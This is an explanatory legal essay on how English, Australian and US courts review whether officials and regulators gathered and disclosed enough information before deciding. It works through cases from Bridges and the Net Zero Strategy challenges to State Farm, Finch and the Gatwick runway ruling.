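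Under the common law, an authority has wide freedom to decide that a subject is not worth looking into. Section 149 removes that freedom where equality is concerned, because Parliament has already decided that equality matters. Sedgemoor District Council lost a case in 2021 after its planning committee allowed a pub to be turned into a house, because there was no evidence that the committee had considered whether the decision had any implications for equality. The threshold for having to inquire is also fairly low. In a 2023 case about recovering overpaid benefits, included in a survey by Tomlinson and colleagues, the government lost because it had not assessed how a new policy might harm disabled people. The court agreed that officials must inquire when they have "grounds to suspect" an effect on equality, even if the effect is not obvious.

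*Bridges*, the facial recognition case against South Wales Police, shows how much this can require when the technology is new. The force breached its duty because it had never investigated whether its software had an unacceptable racial or gender bias. This was a breach even though the force was only running a pilot and the court made no finding that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal was concerned that an authority might overlook the discriminatory effect of a policy that looked neutral. It hoped that any force planning to use such a "novel and controversial technology" would first satisfy itself that everything reasonable had been done to rule out bias. Because the duty cannot be delegated, a force that buys its software cannot just rely on the seller to check for bias.

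On its face, the Court of Appeal's standard for the equality duty, that the police should have done all they reasonably could, is stricter than the irrationality test for the common-law duty. But the equality duty is limited to equality. It covers software that misidentifies black people more often than white people, but is little help to someone concerned about a danger that threatens everyone equally.

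### Deciding not to collect the data

An authority can also lack information because it never gathered it. Tomlinson and colleagues call such failures data gaps and argue that courts can review the decisions that led to them.

In 2021 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, tried to bring such a claim, arguing that the Home Secretary had not collected enough data to justify introducing a cut-off date for one class of immigration applications. Mrs Justice Lieven refused permission for a full hearing. She accepted that there was a duty of inquiry, both under *Tameside* and as an inherent part of section 149, but said that a claimant could enforce it only by showing Wednesbury irrationality, which she called "a necessarily high test". Her view is hard to reconcile with the idea that the equality duty is stricter. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Bridges* carries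 more authority than a High Court judge's refusal of permission, but a government lawyer could still cite her words.

Tomlinson and colleagues find the case encouraging because the Home Secretary did not dispute that the duty applied to collecting data. They reason that if it can be irrational to take one person's house without looking inside, it can also be irrational to run a whole system without finding out how it treats people. The same test applies to both decisions, including when officials never considered collecting the data. They concede that claims about whole systems may be harder to win.

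The principle is sound but has little support. A government concession in a case that fails at the first stage is weak authority. Four recent common-law victories, including *Dawes*, all concern decisions about a particular person, family or project. The better precedents come from the equality duty. In *Regina (DMA and others) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), Knowles considered whether the Home Secretary had to monitor the accommodation she was legally obliged to provide for destitute people whose asylum claims had failed. She lost because she had not monitored whether disabled people were getting it.

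A claimant who cannot rely on the equality duty has to show that no reasonable authority would have gone without the data, and officials can nearly always reply that they preferred to spend the money for collecting it on something else. The claim is stronger if the minister relied on a factual assertion that only the missing data could support, as the Lord Chancellor did with the larger contracts. Officials who have not claimed that a system is safe are much harder to challenge, because they have no such claim to back up with evidence.

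## What has to reach the minister personally

A minister's decision can be unlawful because the minister never saw the necessary information, even if the department held all of it. Ministers cannot read everything in their department's files, so officials choose what goes into the briefing. When someone challenges the decision, the court has to decide whether the officials' knowledge counts as the minister's.

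English law has treated a civil servant's act as the minister's own since the *Carltona* case of 1943, which allows officials to take most decisions in the minister's name. But courts do not treat whatever officials know as the minister's knowledge. If they did, an incomplete briefing would never matter, because the law would assume that the minister knew the missing part. The courts gave their reasons in two cases, one about uranium and the other about a herbal remedy.

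### Letters the minister never saw

In the early 1980s an Australian minister had to decide whether to grant land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners. A commissioner had held an inquiry, in which the statute required him to comment on the harm a grant would do to others, and had recommended the grant. The land included much of a uranium deposit in which the mining company Peko-Wallsend had an interest, but the company had not told the inquiry exactly where the deposit lay, so the commissioner's report understated the harm. The company later wrote to the government to correct the record. Officials did not mention its letters in their briefing to the minister, who approved the grant.

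The High Court of Australia held the decision unlawful in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986). It accepted that a minister cannot read all the relevant papers and may rely on a summary. But if the summary omits a significant fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it. Mr Justice Mason added that nearly every statute giving a power to decide implies that the decision-maker must use the most current material available. The minister was bound to consider the harm to the company, so he could not rely on an account of it that his own department had reason to think was wrong.

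The English case concerned regulations restricting kava-kava, a herbal product. Health shops challenged them, and in *National Association of Health Stores and Another, Regina (on the Application of)* (2005) the Court of Appeal refused to treat officials' knowledge as the minister's. Lord Justice Sedley thought it would embarrass both the government and the courts if a minister could lawfully decide something he knew nothing about because an official knew all about it. The shops still lost their appeal, because the law did not oblige the minister to consider what officials had left out.

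The two cases are consistent, even though the Australian court held the minister responsible for letters that only his officials had read. The difference lies in who is relying on the officials' knowledge. A claimant can use it to show that important material was available and that nobody passed it on, but a minister cannot use it to defend a decision he made without it.

### The 95 per cent strategy

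The leading English application of these rules is in climate policy. The Climate Change Act 2008 sets limits, called carbon budgets, on the country's greenhouse gas emissions over successive five-year periods. The sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, allows 965 million tonnes, 78 per cent below the 1990 level. Section 13 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to prepare policies that he "considers will enable" the budgets to be met, and section 14 requires him to set them out in a report to Parliament.

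The government published its Net Zero Strategy on 19 October 2021, twelve days before it hosted a United Nations climate conference. A junior minister who had been in post for a month approved it on the Secretary of State's behalf. Officials sent him their advice on a Friday evening and asked for an answer by 10 a.m. on Monday.

They advised that the policies whose effects they could quantify would, "if delivered in full", achieve about 95 per cent of the cuts that the sixth budget required. A 42-page annex listed the policies and marked each as quantified or unquantified, but did not give the expected saving from any of them. The department had those figures, because it had added them up to get the 95 per cent. For the remaining 5 per cent, they said that "planned policy work" would identify further options.

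Friends of the Earth and two other campaign groups challenged the strategy. In *Friends of the Earth Ltd & Ors, R (On the Application Of)* (2022), Mr Justice Holgate found the briefing legally insufficient. He held that a minister takes into account only what he personally knows and what the briefing draws to his attention. The risk that individual policies might fail was an obviously material consideration, and the minister could not judge it without knowing how much each policy was supposed to contribute. He could not have learned from his papers, for example, if half of the total came from one untested technology. The minister therefore could not rationally decide how much to rely on the 95 per cent figure, or question whether it was too high.

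The advice on the shortfall had the same defect. Officials did not say which unquantified policies would make up the shortfall, which of the quantified ones they expected to develop further, or whether they had done any calculations. They gave somewhat more detail in court than in the briefing, but still did not answer those questions.

Holgate rejected some of the campaigners' arguments, including that the quantified policies had to add up to 100 per cent. A forecast sixteen years ahead depends on judgement even when expressed in numbers, so the minister could rely partly on policies that nobody could yet quantify, although a larger gap would need a more convincing explanation. Holgate also rejected a complaint that the briefing contained too little about when each policy would take effect. The draft strategy contained a good deal about timing, and officials could decide how much more to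 include. The minister also did not need to see the department's detailed workings.

### A plan "delivered in full"

The court ordered the government to produce a lawful report by the end of March 2023, and the government said it would drop its appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary of State for Business*. Officials then tried to give the next minister, Grant Shapps, the information his predecessor had lacked. Their briefing listed the expected saving from each quantified policy, including small ones such as testing manure before spreading it on fields, and described the risks to each, but the same campaign groups went back to court and won again.

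In November 2022 Shapps received a bar chart that graded the planned savings by how confident officials were of achieving them. Officials had medium confidence or better in just over half of the savings needed for the sixth budget, and low or very low confidence in the rest. Later that month they warned him that the share of the required cuts they could quantify might fall from 95 per cent to nearer 85. By the following March they could quantify 97 per cent, and his office recorded that he found this "very good to see".

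Officials had collected confidence ratings from other departments, on a scale from green to red, but replaced them with written descriptions in the March briefing. If a policy was rated poorly because its future was uncertain, the guidance required officials to begin the description with "Uncertain delivery risk". The civil servant in charge explained that the same colour could cover very different problems, such as a lack of funding and an unproven technology, and could mislead an experienced minister. The campaigners replied that the new wording hid how little confidence officials had.

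In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024), Mr Justice Sheldon held that the law does not prescribe how officials present risk to a minister. They may use colours, numbers or prose, as long as the presentation lets the minister carry out the statutory task. It would not if it misrepresented the real risk officials had identified for a policy, or left out something that mattered.

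The government lost because of two sentences in the advice. In the first, officials told Shapps that the 97 per cent "relies on the package of proposals and Policies being delivered in full". In the second, they advised that it was "reasonable to expect this level of ambition". The government's lawyers said that this only explained how officials had done the calculation, and that some policies would do better than expected and others worse. Sheldon thought that a reader would naturally take it to mean that every policy would deliver all its savings, and he found no evidence that Shapps had read it differently. The government accepted in court that not every policy would do so. Shapps had therefore relied on a false assumption, which made his decision irrational.

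A draft of the published plan, sent to Shapps with the advice, said that some policies would probably fall short. This did not help the government, because nobody had drawn his attention to that passage when advising him about full delivery. The law firm Linklaters notes in *UK High Court rules approval of government's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan* that the court also found that, even if Shapps had understood this, the briefing did not give him enough information to work out which policies would fall short. The government would therefore have lost even on its own reading of the two sentences.

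A department that responds to the 2022 ruling only by sending its minister more figures can still lose in court, as this one did, if it wrongly advises the minister about how reliable they are.

### When a summary is enough

Officials can nearly always summarise how they reached a conclusion. A minister does not have to check a model's equations or read the scientific papers behind it. But ministers need figures when the law requires them personally to judge something that depends on those figures. The Climate Change Act sets numerical targets and makes the Secretary of State alone responsible for the policies to meet them, so the judge readily held that the Secretary of State needed figures. Under the many statutes that set no such target, a claimant would have to show that leaving the figures out was irrational.

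The minister also needs to know how confident officials are, if that could affect how much weight their conclusion deserves. "Uncertain" may be an honest description of a policy that nobody has yet designed, but it is misleading if officials privately think the policy will probably fail. Officials have good reasons to avoid false precision, but they can still convey their confidence by saying in ordinary words what they think and why.

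It is harder to say when officials must report dissent, because the courts have not required them to report every disagreement. The Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the energy secretary had no duty under section 13 to take the Climate Change Committee's advice into account. In 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge to the government's aviation strategy by campaigners who complained that the transport secretary had ignored the committee's advice to limit demand for flights. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the court did not consider everything the campaigners raised obviously material, and that scientific uncertainty about some of aviation's effects on the climate gave the minister more latitude.

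Those disputes were mainly about which policies to adopt, a choice that belongs to ministers. A dispute about whether a figure is reliable is different if the decision depends on that figure. While the 2023 plan was being prepared, the environment department warned the energy department that its projected savings generally represented "maximum feasible savings rather than a likely scenario". A minister who sees such a projection without the warning will probably mistake the best case for the expected one. Under Sheldon's test that would make the briefing misleading, so the doubt has to reach the minister in some form, though not necessarily with the doubter's name or full argument.

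Suppose that a minister has to decide whether to license a laboratory to work on a dangerous animal virus for ten years. The statute says that the minister must be satisfied that the risk to the public is acceptable. Three experts have assessed the risk for the department, and the file contains their reports. The first possible briefing reads:

> Our experts have assessed the risk of an escape and consider it very low. The laboratory's safety systems meet the required standard. We advise that you can be satisfied that the risk is acceptable.

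The second reads:

> An escape could start an outbreak that kills tens of thousands of people. Two of our three experts put the chance of this over ten years at between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 20,000. The third puts it at 1 in 500, because she expects staff to make more mistakes than the manufacturer's tests assume. No laboratory has used this safety system for more than two years, so we have low confidence in all three estimates. We prefer the lower ones because the laboratory will have two independent barriers, and we advise you to grant the licence.

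The first briefing would probably not survive a legal challenge. It does not say how many people could die, and "very low" hides that one expert puts the probability of an outbreak at least forty times higher than the others do. It also attributes a view to all the experts that one of them may not hold. The minister has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and cannot do that without knowing roughly how large it is and how far the experts disagree.

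The second briefing is only a few lines longer and leaves out the experts' methods, their names and nearly all their reasoning. The minister could ask for more work on staff errors, refuse the licence, or accept the officials' advice and grant it. If the minister grants it, a claimant could still argue that the decision was irrational, but would struggle to show that the briefing was inadequate.

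## Hard-look review of agencies in the United States

American judges rely mostly on what the agency wrote down when it decided, whereas English judges often have to work out what a minister considered from briefings and officials' evidence. When a federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite anyone to comment and then explain the final version. If someone challenges the rule, the court judges it on that explanation and the agency's file on the rule.

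Courts did not always give an agency's explanation so much weight. In 1935 a manufacturer challenged Oregon's standards for fruit and vegetable containers, and the Supreme Court upheld them although the agency had given no specific reasons (Wildermuth 2026, *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*). The Court required only that some conceivable facts could justify the standards, and the judges suggested a few themselves, such as better protection for tender berries. Under hard-look review, judges no longer supply reasons on an agency's behalf.

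### A park in Memphis and a television licence

In the 1960s officials planned to run Interstate 40 through Overton Park in Memphis, Tennessee. Federal statutes barred the government from paying for a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Transportation Secretary approved the plan without formally finding that no such alternative existed. When opponents sued, his department defended the decision with sworn statements it had prepared for the litigation.

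*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a plan, never carried out, to build a motorway through a park. The U.S. Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Marshall, sent the case back to the trial court. It held that the judge had to review the material the Secretary of Transportation had when he decided, and that new statements made for the lawsuit were no substitute. As the Secretary had made no formal findings, the judge could order him to make some or could question the officials involved. The Court required a "searching and careful" inquiry into the facts, but it kept the final test narrow and told judges not to substitute their own judgement for the agency's.

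The phrase "hard look" became known through a ruling a few months earlier by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (1970), which hears many challenges to agencies. The ruling ended a sixteen-year dispute over who should run Channel 5 in Boston. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had refused the licence to the company already running the station and given it to a rival. Judge Leventhal wrote that a court should intervene if danger signals suggested that the agency had not taken a hard look at the main problems. He meant that the court should check whether the agency had looked hard. The court found that it had and upheld the Commission's choice. Lawyers now use the phrase for the court's own scrutiny, which makes the review sound more aggressive than Leventhal intended.

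### Seatbelts, airbags and four ways to fail

In 1967 the federal government required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets car safety standards, turned to devices that protect occupants without any action on their part, such as airbags and door-mounted seatbelts that close around the occupant automatically. In 1977 it estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. A rule issued that year required manufacturers to install either airbags or automatic belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. In 1981, with the car industry in difficulty, the agency repealed the requirement before it took effect.

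The agency had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, while the requirement would cost about $1 billion. Insurance companies challenged the repeal of the requirement.

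White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, listed four ways in which an agency would normally act arbitrarily:

- It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely fails to consider "an important aspect of the problem".
- It gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

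All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags. It still believed that airbags worked, so requiring them was the obvious response to a faulty kind of belt, but its explanation never mentioned that option. In court, the manufacturers' side offered reasons against it, including the difficulty of installing airbags in small cars. Justice White refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not relied on them. He added that an agency need not discuss every alternative anyone can think of, but it had to discuss this one because the rule it was repealing already treated airbags as an effective way to comply.

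The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency discounted the surveys, partly because the cars with automatic belts would not start unless the belt was fastened, and White accepted that this was a matter for its experts. But he thought the agency had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so it might protect the many people who wore belts only sometimes. The four dissenters applied the same test but thought the agency had explained itself adequately, if not well.

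White also wrote that an agency may repeal a safety rule, or decline to make one, because it seriously doubts that the rule will work. But it cannot just recite "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the available evidence and, in general, justify acting before looking for more.

The Court sent the matter back to the agency rather than ordering it to require airbags. The Transportation Secretary then adopted a new rule, which the Justice Department said in a later case phased in automatic protection from September 1986. Airbags later saved thousands of lives, but Tatel (2004) noted in another case about the same safety standard that they had also killed some people, especially children and small women. If the judges had ordered airbags in every car in 1983, they would have made that trade-off themselves, without the agency's expertise.

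### Lead in petrol: acting before proof

The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. People also absorbed lead from food, water and old paint, so it was hard to prove how much harm came from cars. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and other companies challenged the order in court.

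Ethyl won at first, when a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rules in January 1975. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required the EPA to establish that cars added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules in March 1976 by five votes to four.

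In *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Wright reasoned for the majority that agencies have no "crystal balls" and must sometimes decide on conflicting evidence, or on almost none. Congress had told the EPA to prevent danger, which it could not do if it waited for proof of harm. Wright treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm could justify a rule, as could a large chance of lesser harm. The agency still had to show a significant risk and explain how it had reached its conclusion from the studies it had.

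Two judges in the majority disagreed about how closely a court should examine the science. Judge Bazelon thought that judges without technical training were dangerously unreliable reviewers of scientific evidence and should concentrate on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing the substance, so they had to learn enough to do it. *State Farm* is closer to Leventhal's view, since White examined the agency's reasoning about how drivers behave, though he deferred to it on the surveys.

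*Ethyl* allows an agency to act before it has proof but does not require it to, and it is little help to someone who complains that the regulator was too lax.

### Nuclear waste and the "frontiers of science"

*Baltimore Gas*, decided less than three weeks before *State Farm*, concerned a regulator's optimistic assumption about nuclear waste. Before licensing a nuclear power station, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects, including those of the radioactive waste. It told its licensing boards to assume that certain long-lived wastes, once sealed in permanent storage, would have no significant effect on the environment, which lawyers called the "zero release" assumption. No permanent store existed, but the Commission's staff believed that someone would develop the technology. On one reading, quoted by Environmental Law Reporter (1983), the assumption meant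 that the waste would have no impact at all on humanity for at least 250,000 years.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the assumption. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC*, the court reasoned that many experts thought long-term disposal highly uncertain, so the record did not support a finding that it posed no substantial risk. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983).

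Justice O'Connor pointed out that the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and judged it too small to affect any individual licence. It had used the zero figure for a limited purpose, in a table that deliberately overstated some other releases. She added that a court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

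It is odd that the court defers more as a prediction goes further beyond the available evidence, since the agency's expertise can support such a prediction less. O'Connor would presumably answer that judges know even less. But the Commission won because it had discussed the possibility that the waste would leak, whereas the car safety agency had not discussed airbags and lost for that reason. An agency that discloses a grave uncertainty and gives a tolerable reason for accepting it is in a much stronger position than one that never mentions it.

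### Changes of policy, costs and missing studies

New administrations often reverse their predecessors' rules, and the Supreme Court has made this fairly easy. For years the FCC did not punish broadcasters for a single swear word used non-literally, but it then decided that even one could be indecent. The Court upheld the change by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). Under that decision, an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

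An agency must explain a change of policy more fully if the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old one, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. For example, an agency that once found a chemical carcinogenic cannot lift its restrictions without addressing that finding. In *FCC v. Fox*, the Supreme Court also distinguished evidence that an agency could readily obtain from evidence that was unobtainable. Researchers cannot deliberately expose one group of children to years of televised swearing and shield another, so the Federal Communications Commission could act without such a study.

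Cost can be an important aspect of the problem. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the statute allowed the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power stations if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA treated cost as irrelevant to that finding and planned to consider it later, when setting emission limits. It estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year. The Court held, by five to four, that the EPA could not reasonably find regulation appropriate without considering its cost. Justice Scalia defined "cost" broadly to include harm to health, which might help people who want more regulation as well as those who want less. The ruling depended on the word "appropriate", though, and some statutes forbid an agency to consider cost.

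*FCC v. Prometheus* (2021) concerned how much evidence an agency has to collect. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on how many broadcasters and newspapers one company could own. It had little data on how this would affect ownership by women and ethnic minorities, but it had repeatedly asked the public for evidence and concluded from what it received that the change was unlikely to harm such ownership. An appeals court wanted better evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Commission, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act imposes no general duty on agencies to conduct or commission their own studies.

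A particular statute may require a study, and *State Farm* still requires an agency to address the relevant data it has. But after *Prometheus*, it is hard to win a case by arguing that the agency should have done its own research. A challenger has a better chance if it does the research itself and submits it before the agency decides.

### Rulings since 2024

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how much a well-chosen comment can achieve. The EPA had decided to reject 23 states' plans for controlling pollution that drifts into other states, and proposed to replace them with a single federal plan. According to *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026), commenters warned that the agency's cost calculations assumed all the states would take part. Some states might drop out, and courts did suspend some of the rejections. The EPA responded by adding a provision that the plan would still apply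 to the remaining states.

Five justices held that this was inadequate, because the provision showed that the EPA knew about the objection but did not explain why the plan still made sense with fewer states. Justice Barrett and three others replied that nobody had shown that the pollution limits would have been different, since the EPA seemed to have set them using national data about each industry. The dissent has some force, because the majority penalised the agency for not answering an objection that may have had a good answer. The ruling was also preliminary, on whether to suspend the plan.

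A year later the Court was more lenient. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), makers of fruit- and dessert-flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the Food and Drug Administration had told them it did not require any particular kind of study, then rejected their applications for lack of rigorous ones. The Court read the agency's earlier guidance as too noncommittal to count as a policy that it could have changed. The agency conceded that it had changed its mind about reading the companies' marketing plans, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether that error mattered. Hickman and colleagues think the ruling turns *Fox* into a more formal two-step test, in which courts ask first whether the agency changed its position and only then whether it explained the change. Wildermuth sees this ruling and the previous year's as continuing an old pattern of review shifting between stricter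 and more lenient versions.

In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. They still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially. In 2025 the Court reinforced that deference for environmental assessments in *Seven County*, a case about a railway. Where Congress has left a choice to an agency, Wildermuth expects little to change, because courts will ask whether the choice was arbitrary instead of whether it was reasonable, and the two tests are probably equivalent.

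In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that "will endanger" covered a significant risk as well as a proven harm. A court today would interpret those words itself, and might side with the 1975 panel. (Congress removed the doubt for air pollution in 1977 by rewriting the Act in more precautionary terms.) If the court agreed that the statute covered risks, it would still defer to the agency on how large the risk was. A regulator who wants to act on uncertain evidence therefore depends more than before on how clearly Congress authorised precaution.

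Judges could blur the legal question with the review of the agency's choice. Bolinder (2026) warns in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that a court might impose its own policy under the name of arbitrariness review, or defer too early and so bring *Chevron* back. He wants judges to settle the legal question first, strictly, and then to be highly deferential about the agency's choice. But a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" mixes law and fact, and lawyers will argue about which part the court should decide and which part the agency should.

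Congress can also bar review altogether. ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* describes *Mullins v. Doe*, a case about the government's power to let people from dangerous countries stay temporarily. The statute barred judicial review of those decisions, and the Court held that challengers could not get around the bar by attacking the process behind them or by arguing under the Administrative Procedure Act that a decision was arbitrary.

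### The written record and silence about a risk

The insurers in *State Farm* could use the agency's published explanation to prove that it had ignored airbags. Arguments made later in court could not make up for the omission, because American judges uphold a decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. They applied this rule as early as the 1940s, in *SEC v. Chenery*.

An English claimant has a harder task because the common law does not impose a general duty on ministers to give reasons, and the government can ask officials to explain in witness statements what they considered, as it did in the Heathrow case. English judges distrust explanations written after the decision, as *Dawes* shows, but they do not limit themselves to the published reasons. A minister's decision letter may omit a danger only because nobody thought it worth mentioning. An American claimant who can point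 to a serious warning in the agency's record, with no response to it, has most of what is needed to prove the breach.

The rule also usually prevents challengers from bringing new evidence to court, so someone who discovers a danger after the agency has decided may have to ask the agency to reconsider. Challengers also have trouble using an agency's private deliberations against it. In the e-cigarette case, an internal memorandum had called the absence of certain long-term or randomised studies a "fatal flaw", which suggested that the agency was secretly applying a stricter test than the one it had announced. The agency said that the memorandum had played no part in its decisions. The Court accepted this because it will not question such an assurance without a strong showing of bad faith.

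## How far an assessment must follow remote and downstream effects

British law requires an environmental impact assessment before a project likely to have significant effects on the environment, such as an oil well or a new runway, can go ahead. This duty gives officials much less freedom than the Tameside duty, which mostly lets them decide what to look into. The regulations list the subjects to cover, including climate, and set a procedure in which the developer writes a report, the public comments on it, and the authority must reach a reasoned conclusion about the effects before it decides. The authority may still approve a harmful project, but as Leggatt (2024), in *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council*, put it, only "with full knowledge of the environmental cost". The American equivalent, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, requires federal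 agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they take major actions that significantly affect the environment.

An effect can be remote because many steps separate it from the project, or because it will probably never happen. Oil from an English well may pass through a refinery and a dozen owners before a driver burns it abroad, but someone will almost certainly burn it. A nuclear reactor could harm its neighbours directly, but a serious accident is very unlikely. The courts have dealt with these two kinds of remoteness mostly in separate cases, and different rules apply to each.

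### The oil at Horse Hill

A developer wanted to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years and expected to produce about 3.3 million tonnes of crude. Burning it would release more than 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Operations on the site would release about 140,000 tonnes. Surrey County Council first told the developer to assess the emissions from burning the oil, but later accepted a report that covered only emissions from the site, which left out nearly 99 per cent of the total. Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the planning permission.

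She lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal but won in the Supreme Court in June 2024, by three votes to two. Everyone in the case agreed that the oil would inevitably be refined and burnt, and that an established method could estimate the emissions. Lord Leggatt and the majority held that this made the emissions an effect of the project. They reasoned that the place of burning did not matter, because greenhouse gases warm the climate wherever they are released, and that refining did not break the causal connection, because it does not change what the oil is for.

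The High Court judge worried that if a steelworks had to count the emissions of every aircraft containing its steel, nobody could finish an assessment. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary of *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the majority answered that oil differs from steel. Steel has many possible uses, so an authority might reasonably think it cannot meaningfully estimate the eventual emissions, but there is no guesswork about what happens to oil.

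Developers often argue that if they leave their oil in the ground, someone else will produce the same amount. Leggatt cited a United Nations report which found that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces worldwide consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the longer term. On those figures, other producers would replace some of the oil, but a substantial part of the emissions would still be additional.

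Lord Sales, dissenting with Lord Richards, thought that an effect "of the project" did not naturally include what customers later do with its product. He also objected on constitutional grounds that national governments deal with these emissions through national policy, and that a local council should not in practice be deciding about them based on its own views. The majority replied that national policy is relevant to whether the council grants permission, but does not excuse it from finding out the consequences first. Lord Sales's objection seems stronger against letting a council refuse an oil well because of global warming than against requiring it to read an estimate of the emissions.

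All five Supreme Court judges rejected the Court of Appeal's view that different councils could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the link between extracting oil and burning it. On agreed facts like these, a council therefore cannot defend its answer by saying that it was not irrational. This is much stricter than the Wednesbury test that applies to most duties of inquiry.

### British rulings since *Finch*

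The Horse Hill oil was certain to be burnt, but later cases show that an effect does not have to be certain to need assessment. *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (Tromans, David and Keating, 2025) describes a case about four proposed poultry units in Shropshire, which would hold 200,000 chickens and produce 3,600 tonnes of manure a year. The manure could go to a plant that turns it into gas and leaves a residue called digestate, which farmers spread on fields. Any harm to rivers would depend on where they spread it. The court still ruled against the council in 2025 because the council's assessment had not considered digestate at all.

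An assessment need not follow a causal chain that is too speculative. Leggatt discussed an Irish case about a cheese factory that needed 450 million litres of milk. Objectors said the factory might increase demand for milk, which might lead farmers to keep more cows. The Irish Supreme Court had called any such increase "entirely elusive, contingent and speculative", and Leggatt considered this consistent with his own approach.

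Developers have also had to support their claims about substitution. In 2024 the High Court ruled against the government's approval of a coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. Tromans and colleagues explain that a decision-maker cannot rely on a bare assertion that a new product will replace imports. It needs to know how much will be replaced, how that amount was calculated, and whether the displaced imports would be sold elsewhere. Under government guidance on offshore oil and gas published in June 2025, all the fuel from a field is now presumed to be burnt eventually unless the developer produces evidence to the contrary. Developers who produce such evidence are still expected to present the full-combustion figure.

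Once an authority has recognised an effect, the courts give it much more freedom over how to assess it. The Court of Appeal made this clear in a 2025 case about a gas-fired power station on Teesside that would capture some of its carbon. The minister accepted that about 20 million tonnes of emissions would be a significant adverse effect, but approved the project. An objector argued that she had to measure the emissions against a benchmark, such as the national carbon budget for the energy sector. The court held that no legal principle required this.

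Airports have benefited most from this freedom. In the Luton Airport case, the assessment gave a figure for emissions from inbound flights, but the minister did not judge their significance. Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court hands down judgment in Luton Airport expansion challenge* (2025) reports that campaigners relied on *Finch* and lost. The High Court accepted that emissions from outbound flights could be compared with national carbon budgets, but that there was no recognised benchmark for those from inbound flights.

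The Gatwick case concerned aircraft emissions other than carbon dioxide, which also warm the climate. The best estimate is that they caused about two thirds of aviation's past warming, although the uncertainty about their effect is eight times greater than for carbon dioxide. The airport had not quantified them. Campaigners pointed to a government multiplier of 1.7 that companies could use to account for these emissions in their own reporting, but the planning inspectors found no agreement on whether any multiplier was suitable. The Transport Secretary said she was disappointed that the airport had not tried to quantify the emissions, but she accepted a qualitative assessment, which concluded that they would probably add to warming.

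In *Barclay and CAGNE v SoS Transport*, Holgate and Dove (2026) refused permission to appeal. The campaigners' barrister accepted that she had to prove irrationality, but argued that the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act before a risk is scientifically certain, required a figure. The judges held that it did not. According to New Law Journal's *Second Gatwick runway given green light* (2026), the refusal ended the challenge.

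The Gatwick ruling is probably a better guide than *Finch* to how British courts would treat a poorly understood danger, because the Gatwick court let the minister rely on a description of an effect that experts had not agreed how to measure.

*Finch* has affected two large North Sea fields but has so far not stopped either for good. In January 2025, Scotland's Court of Session quashed the approvals for the Jackdaw gas field and the Rosebank oil field because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning their output. The judge let work continue but allowed no extraction until ministers decided again whether to approve the fields, according to The Press and Journal's *North Sea firms will press ahead despite Rosebank and Jackdaw ruled 'unlawful'*.

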